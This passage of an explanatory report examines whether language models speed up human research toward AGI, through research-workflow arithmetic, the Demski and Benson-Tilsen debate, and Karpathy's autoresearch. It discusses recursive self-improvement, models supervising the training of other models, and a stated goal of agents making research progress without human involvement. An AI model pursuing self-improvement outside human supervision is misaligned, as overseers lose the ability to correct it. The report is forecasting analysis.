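# Could Language Models Speed Up the Building of AGI by Helping Its Human Designers?

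## What is being asked, and how AI research is done

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an old goal of computer science, is a machine that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Several companies are trying to build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers now use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in their own work. Even if a language model never becomes an AGI, it might bring AGI closer by helping these researchers work faster. Whether it does depends on what they spend their time on and which part of the work holds up the rest.

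### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

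Prediction is only the first stage of training. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski about how soon AGI will come, Demski describes two stages that developers added later. With ChatGPT, in late 2022, they began to train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. In September 2024, they added training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, the developers keep the chains that end in a right answer, and further training makes the model reason more like those.

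Developers also connect models to software so that they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can lay out a printed circuit board in a design program and draft a tax return from a wage form (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

### What people mean by AGI

Fortune (2025) gives the traditional definition of AGI, an AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the more commercial definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that had practised every common office job might meet the charter's definition but not the traditional one, if it couldn't do tasks nobody had trained it for.

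Google DeepMind grades AI systems by level rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, the levels run from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" (the 90th percentile of human performance) to "superintelligent" (better than everyone). They cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging one's own work. The 2025 update of DeepMind's paper rated the models of the time as "emerging".

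Some people now apply the term AGI to existing models. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that the important word is "general", because earlier systems such as the Go program AlphaGo each had one purpose, while language models turned out to have many. Fried reports that in September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. People who use the term this way tend to keep "superintelligence" for what comes next, as Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, do in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 OpenAI statement.

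For the question of timing, we use "AGI" in the demanding sense of a system that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can, including tasks unlike those in its training. Anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra is already AGI can take the question to be about the first system that meets this definition.

### Three claims that sound alike

People often run together three claims about language models and AGI, although evidence for one may say little about the others.

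1. Language models will grow into AGI. Brockman holds this view. In an interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says of text models that "it is going to go to AGI".
2. Language models will build AGI on their own. Here the models run the research. They set the goals, choose the experiments and design their successor, which may then design its own. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement.
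3. Language models will help people build AGI sooner. Here people still set the goals and choose the directions, and the models do work for them. This is assistance.

This report is about the third claim, which can be true even if the first is false. A tool can help people build something without becoming that thing itself, as software has helped engineers design faster computer chips for decades. Benson-Tilsen suspects that an unstated assumption of this kind is often behind confident forecasts of early AGI. The assumption is that present systems are not very creative but don't need to be, as long as they help human researchers build creative AI within a couple of years.

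The third claim can also be true when the second is false. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* objects to forecasting research progress from the size of the projects that models can finish alone. It argues that, for now, it is better for people and models to work together, each covering what the other does badly, to shorten the researcher's feedback loop, which is the time between trying something and finding out whether it worked.

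The boundary between assistance and self-improvement is blurred. According to Fried, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, though people decided to build it. Altman said at a conference in November 2026 that self-improvement, like AGI, has no sharp starting line. According to *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, he added that OpenAI uses its AI to speed up work on its next models. But he answered "absolutely not" about AI that designs the next model and keeps improving itself without human supervision. By that account, the third claim still described OpenAI, the leading company, in late 2026.

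### One research project from start to finish

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the research group Epoch AI asked AI researchers what their work consists of, to find out where automation would be easiest and where it would matter most. In a made-up but typical project, a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if it trained longer on the passages it predicts poorly.

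That suspicion is the idea, and it takes insight but no computing power. Like it, most ideas in AI research adjust a method that already works. A few would matter far more. A key idea is an algorithmic insight without which nobody can build AGI, however well they do everything else. People disagree about how many of those are still missing, if any. Some ideas go further and replace the paradigm, the basic way of building AI, which is currently to train large networks to predict text. A new paradigm changes the method, not just its scale. Whether a change counts as a new paradigm is not always obvious. Demski calls the two later training stages "pivots" but counts both as changes within language-model technology.

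Next, a research group has to choose which ideas to test. It usually has more ideas than it can test, and it has no rule for deciding which are worth the next month of work. Researchers call the judgement used to make this choice "research taste".

The next step is writing the code, which is mostly labour. The researcher has to change the training program, build a baseline (the unmodified version, for comparison) and hunt for bugs. Language models have plainly changed this part of the job. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel describes giving a model a piece of research that would have taken him or a student a day or two, including the analysis, the plots and some follow-up experiments. It took fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar. His list of research tasks a model can now do includes writing experiment code, building baselines, monitoring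 running jobs, debugging and analysis.

His experiments were evidently small. Larger experiments are limited by how long the computers take to run them, no matter who wrote the code. In the hypothetical project, the researcher first trains several pairs of small models, identical except that one model in each pair spends longer on the hard passages. Several pairs are needed because some runs turn out better than others by chance. If the small models improve, the researcher repeats the test on bigger ones, since a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. These tests use experiment compute, which is the computing power used for testing ideas rather than for training or running the final model. A company has a limited amount of it, and its researchers compete for it.

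Analysing the results takes both labour and judgement. Suppose the modified models perform two per cent better. The gain may be real, or it may come from a bug or from the researcher tuning the new version more carefully than the old one. A language model can draw the graph in seconds, but someone still has to decide whether the improvement is real.

The last step, which also takes judgement, is to decide whether the change goes into the company's next big model. According to Fried, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. A mistake at that size is expensive, so senior people usually make the decision, and they want to see results from more than one scale first.

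The process is less orderly than this description suggests, because most ideas fail at some stage and send the researcher back to the beginning. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, provides rare evidence of how much work goes into failed ideas. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, or about four per cent each on average. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated, with great uncertainty, that each one per cent gain in speed took 16 hours of human work. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that did not work.

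### Why ten times faster is not ten times faster

Suppose a language model makes the coding in the invented project ten times faster and changes nothing else. The numbers of days below are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Step | What it mainly takes | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | Judgement | 3 | 3 |
| Choosing it over others | Judgement | 2 | 2 |
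| Writing and debugging code | Labour | 20 | 2 |
| Small experiments | Computing power | 10 | 10 |
| Large experiments | Computing power | 15 | 15 |
| Reading the results | Labour and judgement | 8 | 8 |
| Deciding what to scale up | Judgement | 2 | 2 |
| Whole project | | 60 | 42 |

The project is about 1.4 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other steps would still take 40 days, so faster coding alone could not make the project more than 1.5 times faster.

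Much confusion comes from mixing up two measures of speed. The researcher speedup is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they now get done with it. In the example, people's own work fell from 35 days to 17, while the machines still took 25 days. Without AI, the researcher would have to do everything, including thinking, about twice as fast to finish on the same day, so the tenfold gain in coding is a researcher speedup of about two.

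The progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than before. It is usually much smaller than the researcher speedup, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and because part of the improvement in AI comes from training with more computing power, which faster coding does not provide.

In practice, researchers would use the days they saved to start another project, or try variations that used to be too much trouble to code, until they ran short of experiment compute. This makes the researcher speedup hard to infer from any single task. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He concludes that coding agents alone gave Anthropic a researcher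 speedup of more than two, given standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is as useful as it used to be, but some of his colleagues disagree.

Measuring the progress speedup requires looking at the models themselves. METR took this approach in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asking forecasters about a "3X acceleration of progress" defined by the pace of growth. The nearest thing to a measurement at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. Even a solid figure of this kind would describe progress on language models, and people who accept it could still disagree about whether that is also progress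 towards AGI.

### The two answers

Those who think language models will bring AGI sooner point to the work in the middle of a research project, such as coding and checking. Models already do much of this work, which should let researchers test more ideas in a year and find the ones AGI needs sooner, even if the models don't think of those ideas themselves.

Skeptics say that help from language models matters only if the key ideas for AGI already exist. Benson-Tilsen thinks that building a very strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, and that people have few of them so far. If one is missing, a tool for carrying out ideas cannot supply it, and researchers with better tools will only finish the wrong projects faster.

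## The case that language models bring AGI closer by doing the work around the ideas

The idea that machines might speed up the design of better machines is nearly as old as AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

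This argument applies only once the first such machine exists, so it gives no reason to expect that machine sooner. People would have to design it, and Good thought they would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the speedup can come before AGI. In his view, AI research consists of many separate tasks, and developers can automate them one by one with programs that each do a narrow job. Research gets faster as the automated share grows, and no single program has to be an AGI or redesign itself. Assisting human researchers is the same process at the stage when only some of the tasks are automated.

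Victor Taelin, a programmer, applied this general point to language models in a social-media forecast, reproduced in a forum thread called *Interesting tweet*. He thought that language models memorise and interpolate, can't make scientific discoveries, and are not enough for AGI. But he still thought AGI more likely than not in 2026, because something like GPT-6 would automate so much human research that AGI would follow within six months of the model's public launch. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If that is the model he had in mind, the six months run until about March 2027. Most of the case for assistance doesn't depend on such near dates.

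### Demski's argument

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gave a much fuller version of the case in his 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen. Demski calls the models of that year "AGI" because they are much more general than a chess program. He uses "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a later system that does almost anything better than people can. His forecasts are about ASI, which is at least as hard to build as AGI in the strict sense.

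Demski starts with the training methods AI companies have already used. A model that only learns to predict human text can at best do what people write a lot about. Training on people's judgements raised that limit, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. The gain is smaller in practice, because the companies often collect the judgements in a hurry and the model learns only part of what the judges know. Training on checkable answers raised the limit again, because a computer can confirm that a solution is right even if no person could have found it. Demski puts the limit of the current approach at roughly whatever people can test, which may be far above human performance.

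For timing, the ceilings matter less than the fact that the companies changed methods when the old one was no longer enough. Demski had wondered whether they were too committed to making the same kind of model bigger. The release of o1, OpenAI's first model trained on checkable answers, persuaded him that they could still innovate.

If language models take over the laborious parts of research, the engineers have more time to think and try more methods, and changes as large as the two so far start to come more often. Up to 2025, they had come about once every two years. If AGI is three such changes away, the wait is six years at that pace, or three if the models' help doubles it. If AGI is twenty changes away, doubling the pace cuts the wait from forty years to twenty, which saves more time but still leaves AGI a long way off. Both estimates assume that the missing pieces resemble those the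 companies have been finding, but Benson-Tilsen thinks they are far rarer.

Demski also has an answer to people who expect one obstacle after another. At a live debate between him and Benson-Tilsen, an audience member compared the situation to whack-a-mole. Skeptics name a weakness of language models, optimists suggest a fix, and skeptics name another weakness. The analogy implies that nobody should expect AGI soon without a general theory of intelligence that deals with all the weaknesses, including those nobody has noticed yet.

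Demski thinks the whack-a-mole analogy works for AI safety but not for capabilities. Once a system is superintelligent, the first safety problem its makers miss could kill everyone. When an attempt to make a model more capable fails, researchers lose some time and money and can try again. They can also usually see whether an attempt worked, so they can keep fixing weaknesses one at a time without a general theory. They only need to fix the weaknesses that stop models from being useful in research, and then the models can help with the rest.

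The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a person learns from, helped change Demski's mind. He had suspected that language models need vastly more text than people because of something basic in their design. But contestants matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by making a few changes to the architecture and more passes over the same text. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is very weak by later standards. Demski replied that the contestants had small budgets and that a company that took the problem seriously could probably go much further. The result doesn't show how much further, but it suggests that a weakness that looks like a missing key idea can be a problem nobody has had much reason to work on.

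#### Thirty years of work in a few weeks

The best argument for assistance is probably the one in Demski's closing statement, because it assumes so little about the models' abilities. He imagines language models after two more years of improvement at the usual rate. They make things up less often and can work with more text at once, and writing software by describing it in plain English mostly works. They may still have hardly any creativity.

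Demski thinks that this could be enough, because AI research has always had far more ideas than people to carry them out. His example is cognitive architecture, a field whose researchers try to assemble a whole mind from parts such as memory and planning. A professor may have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If building such a system took a few weeks, researchers could try all the field's untried ideas. They would also find out much sooner which of their beliefs were wrong, and he expects people who get quick answers to have better ideas.

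A second benefit is that language models could combine ideas that people have already published. A paper typically reports one improvement, and Demski thinks the failure to combine these improvements in one system has held AI back for more than fifty years. A model with no originality could still search the whole literature, which no person has time to read and implement, and write the best code that people know how to write for a given problem.

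The thirty-year example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because work on cognitive architectures is largely programming and involves much less waiting for experiments than research on large neural networks.

Demski began the debate with an estimate of about 50 per cent for a runaway improvement in AI by around 2030 and ended it at about 30. He lowered his estimate after working through the dates. If methods changed once every two years, people would make only one or two more changes before models became a large help in research. Either those changes would have to be enough to bring about the runaway improvement, or growth in the size of models would have to bring it about before the money for that growth ran short, around 2028. He also granted that his case might need models to be at least slightly creative, depending on what the word means, since models with no creativity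 might not lead to the wave of innovation he expects.

### Ideas that nobody has tested

Demski's untried ideas are central to another argument, that a commenter made to Benson-Tilsen online in 2025. The commenter held that people already have good ideas for AGI, and that the hard part is turning a promising idea into a working prototype. Many ideas therefore stay untested, and nobody knows whether they are any good. The commenter had some such ideas, and expected to work at least ten times faster once a model could write the prototypes and run the experiments from start to finish.

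If this is right, the benefit extends beyond the largest companies. Small ones such as Sakana AI and Liquid AI pursue less standard methods, some of which may need less computing power, and they can use freely available models that are only months behind the best. Benson-Tilsen believes the large companies are not working on the ideas that AGI needs, but their models could still speed up someone else who is.

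Benson-Tilsen objected that models are good at writing common kinds of programs but much worse at anything new, and the ideas for AGI would be new. The commenter had found otherwise. Over a few turns of conversation, GPT-4, a 2023 model, had solved a programming problem that the commenter did not know how to begin and could find no example of online. That problem was unusual, but it had a clear specification. Turning a new theory of how minds work into a program that really tests it may be harder, because the researcher often doesn't yet know exactly what the program should do.

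The replies to Taelin's post in *Interesting tweet* make much the same case. One person asked how a model that cannot make discoveries could automate research. Another answered that it could quickly search published ideas and write the code to test new ones. Someone added that most of models' own ideas are garbage, but that better testing would make it easier to find the few that aren't. A commenter also claimed that there is already enough computing power to test most ideas, though researchers who compete for experiment compute inside AI companies would probably disagree.

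#### A worked example

Suppose researchers have a large pool of untested ideas, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of working. If *p* is the chance that a single trial succeeds, the first success takes 1/*p* trials on average, which here is 20. That comes to 120 weeks if each trial takes six weeks, but only 20 weeks if each takes one.

Results can vary a good deal from the average through luck, so the chance of a success within one year is also useful. The chance of at least one success in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that needs six weeks per trial finishes eight in a year, and a team that needs one week finishes 52.

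| | Six weeks a trial | One week a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time to first success | 120 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Trials finished in a year | 8 | 52 |
| Chance of success within the year | 34% | 93% |
| The same, if there is only an even chance that the pool is any good | 17% | 47% |
| The same, if no idea in the pool can work | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows no gain from faster testing, as the skeptics say. The row above it is for someone who thinks the pool is equally likely to be good, with each idea having a 1 in 20 chance of working, or to contain nothing that works. For that person, faster testing still nearly triples the chance of success within a year, but the chance stays below one half.

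The faster team does learn more from failure. Suppose both teams start with even odds that the pool is good, and neither has a success all year. After eight failures, the slower team should still put the chance at about 40 per cent and can reasonably carry on. After 52 failures, the faster team should put it at about 6 per cent and start looking for ideas elsewhere. This is one way to understand Demski's remark about quick answers leading to better ideas. Learning sooner that a pool is probably bad helps only if people can then find better ideas, and language models may not help with that.

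Two of the assumptions are generous. One is that every idea has the same chance of working. Researchers usually test the most promising ideas first, so the ones they had no time for are probably worse on average, and extra trials are worth less than the example suggests.

The other is the fall in trial length from six weeks to one, which requires every part of a trial to get faster, including the computer time. In the invented project described earlier, coding became ten times faster but the whole project became only 1.4 times faster. At that rate, a six-week trial would take a little over four weeks, and the expected wait would fall from 120 weeks to 84, which is a real saving but much smaller than a fall to 20 weeks.

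### Why weak researchers can be good assistants

Language models have often done poorly when asked to do AI research alone. Daniel Paleka, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that this doesn't mean they are poor at helping human researchers.

His reason is that a complete research project depends on taste, having ideas and other abilities that nobody knows how to teach a model directly. A developer could try to teach them by trial and error, rewarding the model when one of its ideas leads to a good result. But testing each idea takes coding and experiments, so the model gets few rewards, long after it had the ideas that earned them.

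Many of the smaller tasks inside a project don't have this problem. Paleka lists turning instructions into efficient code, working out what a researcher meant by a vague request, running experiments and fixing small problems that come up, looking for suspicious logic in code, spotting oddities in data, and reporting when a run goes wrong. These tasks take up a lot of a researcher's time. Developers can produce many examples of each, with a way to score the model's answers. And since people do this work by typing, an AI company can record its researchers doing it and train a model to imitate them.

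Paleka concludes from this that large gains are possible without any new invention in machine learning. The case for assistance depends on this. If useful assistants themselves required a missing key idea, researchers would have to find that idea without them, so the assistants could not help them reach AGI sooner.

Suppose a model can do nine of a project's ten steps but always fails at the tenth. Working alone, it never finishes a project, so it scores zero on a test of autonomous research. Working with a person who does the tenth step, it might save most of the labour. The essay's title still goes a little too far, because a bad score is some evidence about how useful the model will be. If the model fails at random steps instead of always the same one, those errors lower its score, and they also force the person to check everything, which can use up much of the time saved.

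Raffel, whose fifteen-minute experiment was an example of this help, gives a reason to think that speed in the middle of a project matters. A very successful junior researcher once told him that he had decided all the other researchers he knew were smarter, so he resolved to get very good at running experiments quickly, and he credited his success to that. This is one person's account of his own career, but it fits the view that good ideas are easier to find than good tests of them. Raffel points out that anyone who can instruct a model now has much of the same skill.

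Raffel also expects quicker experiments to change which projects people pursue. A researcher who has spent a year on a project that turned out only fairly well will understandably want to publish it. If the project took a week, it is easier to drop it and try something more ambitious. Models can also work on several ideas at once if there is enough computing power. In the worked example, a team that ran six trials side by side, each lasting six weeks, would finish about as many in a year as a team that ran one a week. The first team would need enough computers for six experiments at a time, though, and would learn less from each trial before starting the next.

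Language models also make weak research easier to produce. In March 2026 Raffel was already getting drafts from prospective students for which he suspected a model had come up with the idea, written the code, run the experiments and written the paper. He expected mediocre submissions to overwhelm conferences within a year or so. Reading them takes up some of the time that models save researchers. Raffel hoped models could also help review submissions by re-running the experiments, which human reviewers almost never have time to do.

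### Karpathy's autoresearch

An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shows how few resources a trial can need. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) tries to improve the training of another language model. He describes the program in his announcement, which Garry's List reproduces in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*. He took the core of nanochat, his open-source program for training language models, and cut it down to a single file of about 630 lines that runs on one GPU.

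A person writes the agent's instructions in a text file and revises them over time. The agent edits the training code, where it may change the design of the network, the method that adjusts the network's numbers, or any of the settings. After each edit it trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures the validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the loss has gone down, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

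The fixed time limit makes the experiments easy to compare. A bigger network, for example, may learn more from each passage but gets through fewer passages in five minutes, and the loss reflects both effects. But the best program for one kind of computer may not be the best for another, so people with different machines can't compare their results directly.

Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* that agents made 110 changes to nanochat's code in 12 hours, lowering validation loss without slowing training. Over about a month, the time nanochat needed to train a GPT-2-level model on an eight-GPU machine fell from three hours to two. People were also improving the program, so the agents should not be credited with the whole reduction.

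If each of these five-minute trials had a 1 in 20 chance of success, the first success would take an hour and forty minutes on average. A person who had to write the code for every trial would take much longer. Autoresearch fits the case for assistance because it tests a large number of ideas using very little human time.

The trials take so little time and computing because the program is short, the model is small, and five minutes of training are enough to produce a score. An idea for AGI may have none of these advantages. Someone with a new theory of how a machine could form its own concepts might need months to work out what to measure, and a first prototype might well predict text worse than an ordinary language model. An agent that keeps only the edits that lower the loss would discard that prototype after five minutes.

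Karpathy's stated goal is for agents to make the fastest possible progress indefinitely without any involvement from the person who set them up, which would go beyond assistance. In the version he released, the agent picks the experiments, but a person chooses the starting program, the time limit and the measure of success, and rewrites the instructions when the results are disappointing.

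## The reply that they help only if the key ideas already exist

Ada Lovelace gave the oldest version of the skeptics' reply in 1843, in her notes to an article she had translated about the Analytical Engine. This was a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Its purpose was "to assist us in making available what we are already acquainted with".

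She still expected the engine to help with discovery. Its users wouldn't have to know an answer in advance, as long as they knew which operations led to it. Astronomers' calculations of the Moon's motion agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients, and they disagreed even about the sign of fourteen. The engine would do such arithmetic correctly. Lovelace also thought that people would understand a subject more deeply by putting it into a form the machine could work on. She was less hopeful about making up formulas arbitrarily and running the engine on them, which might produce unexpected numbers but probably not useful ones. Karpathy's autoresearch comes fairly close to that method, but it uses a score to separate the useful results from the rest.

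Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He quoted her remark about originating but left out her sentence about assistance, and his answer mostly defends the idea that a machine could think for itself. He argued that Lovelace had seen no evidence of such a machine, but that this didn't show nobody could build one. Turing's own machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully what they would do. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise anyone assume that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Since nobody does, working out the consequences of known facts is valuable in itself.

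A missing key idea could be one of those consequences. An audience member at the live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski called the full set of them the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. If that set contains the ideas needed for AGI, a machine that only combines existing ideas and deduces things from them could eventually find them. Benson-Tilsen doubts that existing concepts are enough.

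Turing also compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea put into them produces less than one new idea on average. A few resemble the large pile and turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could do the same, and admitted he had no convincing argument that it could.

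If each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas, and *k* is less than one, a single idea produces 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), ideas in total, which is two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If nobody supplies the first idea, the total is zero whatever the value of *k*, and skeptics make roughly this argument about language models. But people and machines working together may have a higher *k* than either would alone, since the result of a quick experiment can give a person the next idea.

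### Whether any key ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen has given the fullest modern version of the reply. He set out its basis in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), published under the name TsviBT. In the 2025 debate with Demski, he applied it to whether language models can help AGI's designers.

He starts from the claim that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas as basic as gradient descent (adjusting a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors), probability distributions and universal computation. His main reason is that complicated things don't work by accident. A heap of steel won't hold up traffic unless someone has solved the problem of bearing loads, and most computer programs don't become more and more capable by themselves.

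Benson-Tilsen thinks evolution, which produced general intelligence without understanding it, had a much richer search than AI researchers have. Evolution tests each small genetic change to the brain by its effect on a whole life, so it can improve mental processes that take half a second or five years. AI researchers mostly score short tasks and test most of their changes in small training runs. He therefore expects them to find improvements that show up quickly and miss others that matter only over years of thinking. He expects people to build AGI in about a millionth of the time evolution took, which could still be many decades.

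Max H, a commenter on the 2023 essay, drew the opposite lesson from evolution. Evolution is an extremely crude way to design anything, yet it overcame every obstacle to general intelligence. Max H concluded that there can't be very many hard obstacles, and that language models are evidence that people can get past at least some of them much faster.

TsviBT argues that more computing power does not remove the need for new ideas, because someone still has to find the general methods that use it. People who disagree often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton observed that such methods have repeatedly beaten programs full of human knowledge about a particular task. TsviBT accepts that observation. His example of a general method is self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to master chess and Go. Children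 also learn by playing with and against each other, but their play is much richer, and he thinks that what makes it richer includes ideas nobody has yet put into a program.

Demski agrees that superintelligence needs further ideas, but he expects them to be much easier to find. He also objects to the analogy with steel, because it shows only that someone has to do the work, not how much work is left. Scrap metal doesn't assemble itself, but that doesn't mean bridges are a long way off when engineers are busy trying to build one.

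Benson-Tilsen next claims that there is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the key ideas. He doesn't think that the abilities of language models, the obvious candidate, provide it. When a person speaks sensibly about an advanced branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person understands it and could apply it to new cases. Benson-Tilsen thinks that this inference fails for language models, because they learn from so many examples of people speaking sensibly. He says that when a model does something impressive, people conclude that the model is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also consider that the task needed less intelligence than they thought. He compares this to someone who has never heard of the web typing a few words into a search engine, seeing a fine poem appear, and concluding that the computer is a poet.

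Demski partly agrees with Benson-Tilsen. He had expected a machine that converses so fluently to understand more than language models did in 2025. He had also found that they explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked about something new. Models have become far stronger at mathematics since then, so this part of Benson-Tilsen's case needs newer evidence than the debate provides. Benson-Tilsen's logical point does not depend on the date. A list of tasks that a model can do, however long, doesn't by itself show how the model does them or what it would do outside the list.

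Benson-Tilsen thinks it unlikely that a model has absorbed the missing ideas from human writing without anyone noticing, because people rarely write down the thinking that leads to a discovery. They publish the result and leave out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small judgements that made them drop one line of thought for another. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have described how they think, but they could report only what they noticed. In a comment on the 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen says that learning how to think from published text is like trying to work out the insides of a metal-casting machine from changes in commodity prices.

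This argument is stronger against models that only imitate text than against those that also learn by trial and error. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers doesn't need a record of how people solved them. Demski expects that a model trained this way to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions. But it can only practise where answers can be checked, and nobody has an answer key for theories of how minds work.

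### Whether more time produces more ideas

Language models could help researchers find any missing key ideas by freeing them from routine work. But Benson-Tilsen doesn't think that ten times as much spare time would bring such ideas ten times faster. Going by the history of ideas, he says that most people probably never have one, a lucky person has one, and "an epochal genius" has several. He thinks they probably come from long struggle with a problem and deep familiarity with it.

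He also thinks hiring more people doesn't help much, because some ideas can't come until others have. A thousand physicists in 1700 could not have divided up the work on quantum mechanics. In the 2023 essay he adds that the number of people doing original work on intelligence has grown much more slowly than the computing power used for AI, because many of the new researchers apply and vary the same few ideas.

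He also thinks the large AI companies are mostly working on something else. "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" he asks Demski. On this view, a measured speedup at OpenAI or Anthropic is almost no evidence about when AGI will come.

Someone outside those companies could still use their models to test a new idea. But if Benson-Tilsen is right that models are worse at implementing more novel ideas, they help least with the ideas that matter most. If the idea in the 60-day project described earlier were so unusual that a model could only halve the coding time, the project would be 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.4.

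Demski replies that fields differ in how they advance. In his experience, a programmer can usually make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding a few things to improve. Rocket engines are presumably harder, but he imagines that an engineer might still improve them several times in a career without being a genius. He thinks a field is easier to advance when easy improvements remain, related technologies keep getting better, and researchers can quickly find out whether something worked. In his view, AI has plenty of easy improvements left and researchers can often test ideas quickly. Better computer chips help too, though both men doubt that chips alone would be enough within a decade.

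Recent results in other sciences support Demski on the value of quick feedback. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution in mathematics or program search costs almost nothing, so programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. The same approach doesn't carry over directly to biomedicine, where a test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

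AI research probably falls somewhere between the two. A researcher can test a change to a training program in minutes if it should lower a small model's error straight away, but the test could take years if the change should make a system think better after years of experience. Demski and Benson-Tilsen may both be right about feedback, because Demski is mostly talking about the changes AI companies have been making and Benson-Tilsen about changes that the companies' tests wouldn't pick up.

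Demski challenges him on this point. Benson-Tilsen uses great discoveries in the history of thought, rather than the recent history of AI, to predict how AGI will come about, and Demski asks what justifies leaving the recent history out. He argues that progress in linguistics is no reason to expect progress in physics, but it would be if linguists became excited about physics and started working hard on it. The AI companies are trying to build AGI, so their record should count as some evidence of how it will come about.

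Benson-Tilsen replies by comparing AI to vehicles, which became enormously more powerful only because people invented engines. Somebody who saw the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight might have predicted that a horse-drawn carriage would soon pull a skyscraper. He thinks AI will likewise keep improving through new kinds of ideas, which will take over as the old ones run out.

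The analogy weakens the case for assistance less than he may intend. If progress comes from a series of new ideas, anything that helps people reach the next one sooner brings AGI closer, and Demski argued that language models will do this. Whether they do depends on how people arrive at such ideas.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on the 2023 essay, suggests that it depends partly on timing. When researchers have just acquired new parts, an expert can often find a good experiment by intuition, without understanding why it works. Once they have had the same parts for years and tried most of the obvious combinations, further progress requires real understanding. In 2023 he thought that language models had supplied many new parts that people had not had time to try, but that progress might still stop before AGI, and that no theory could predict whether it would. Faster experiments would help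 researchers find any useful combinations sooner, but would also exhaust the available ones sooner.

### How three past advances came about

If Benson-Tilsen is right about how AI progresses, the biggest steps of the past decade should look like rare insights. The transformer, scaling, and reasoning models are the obvious ones to check.

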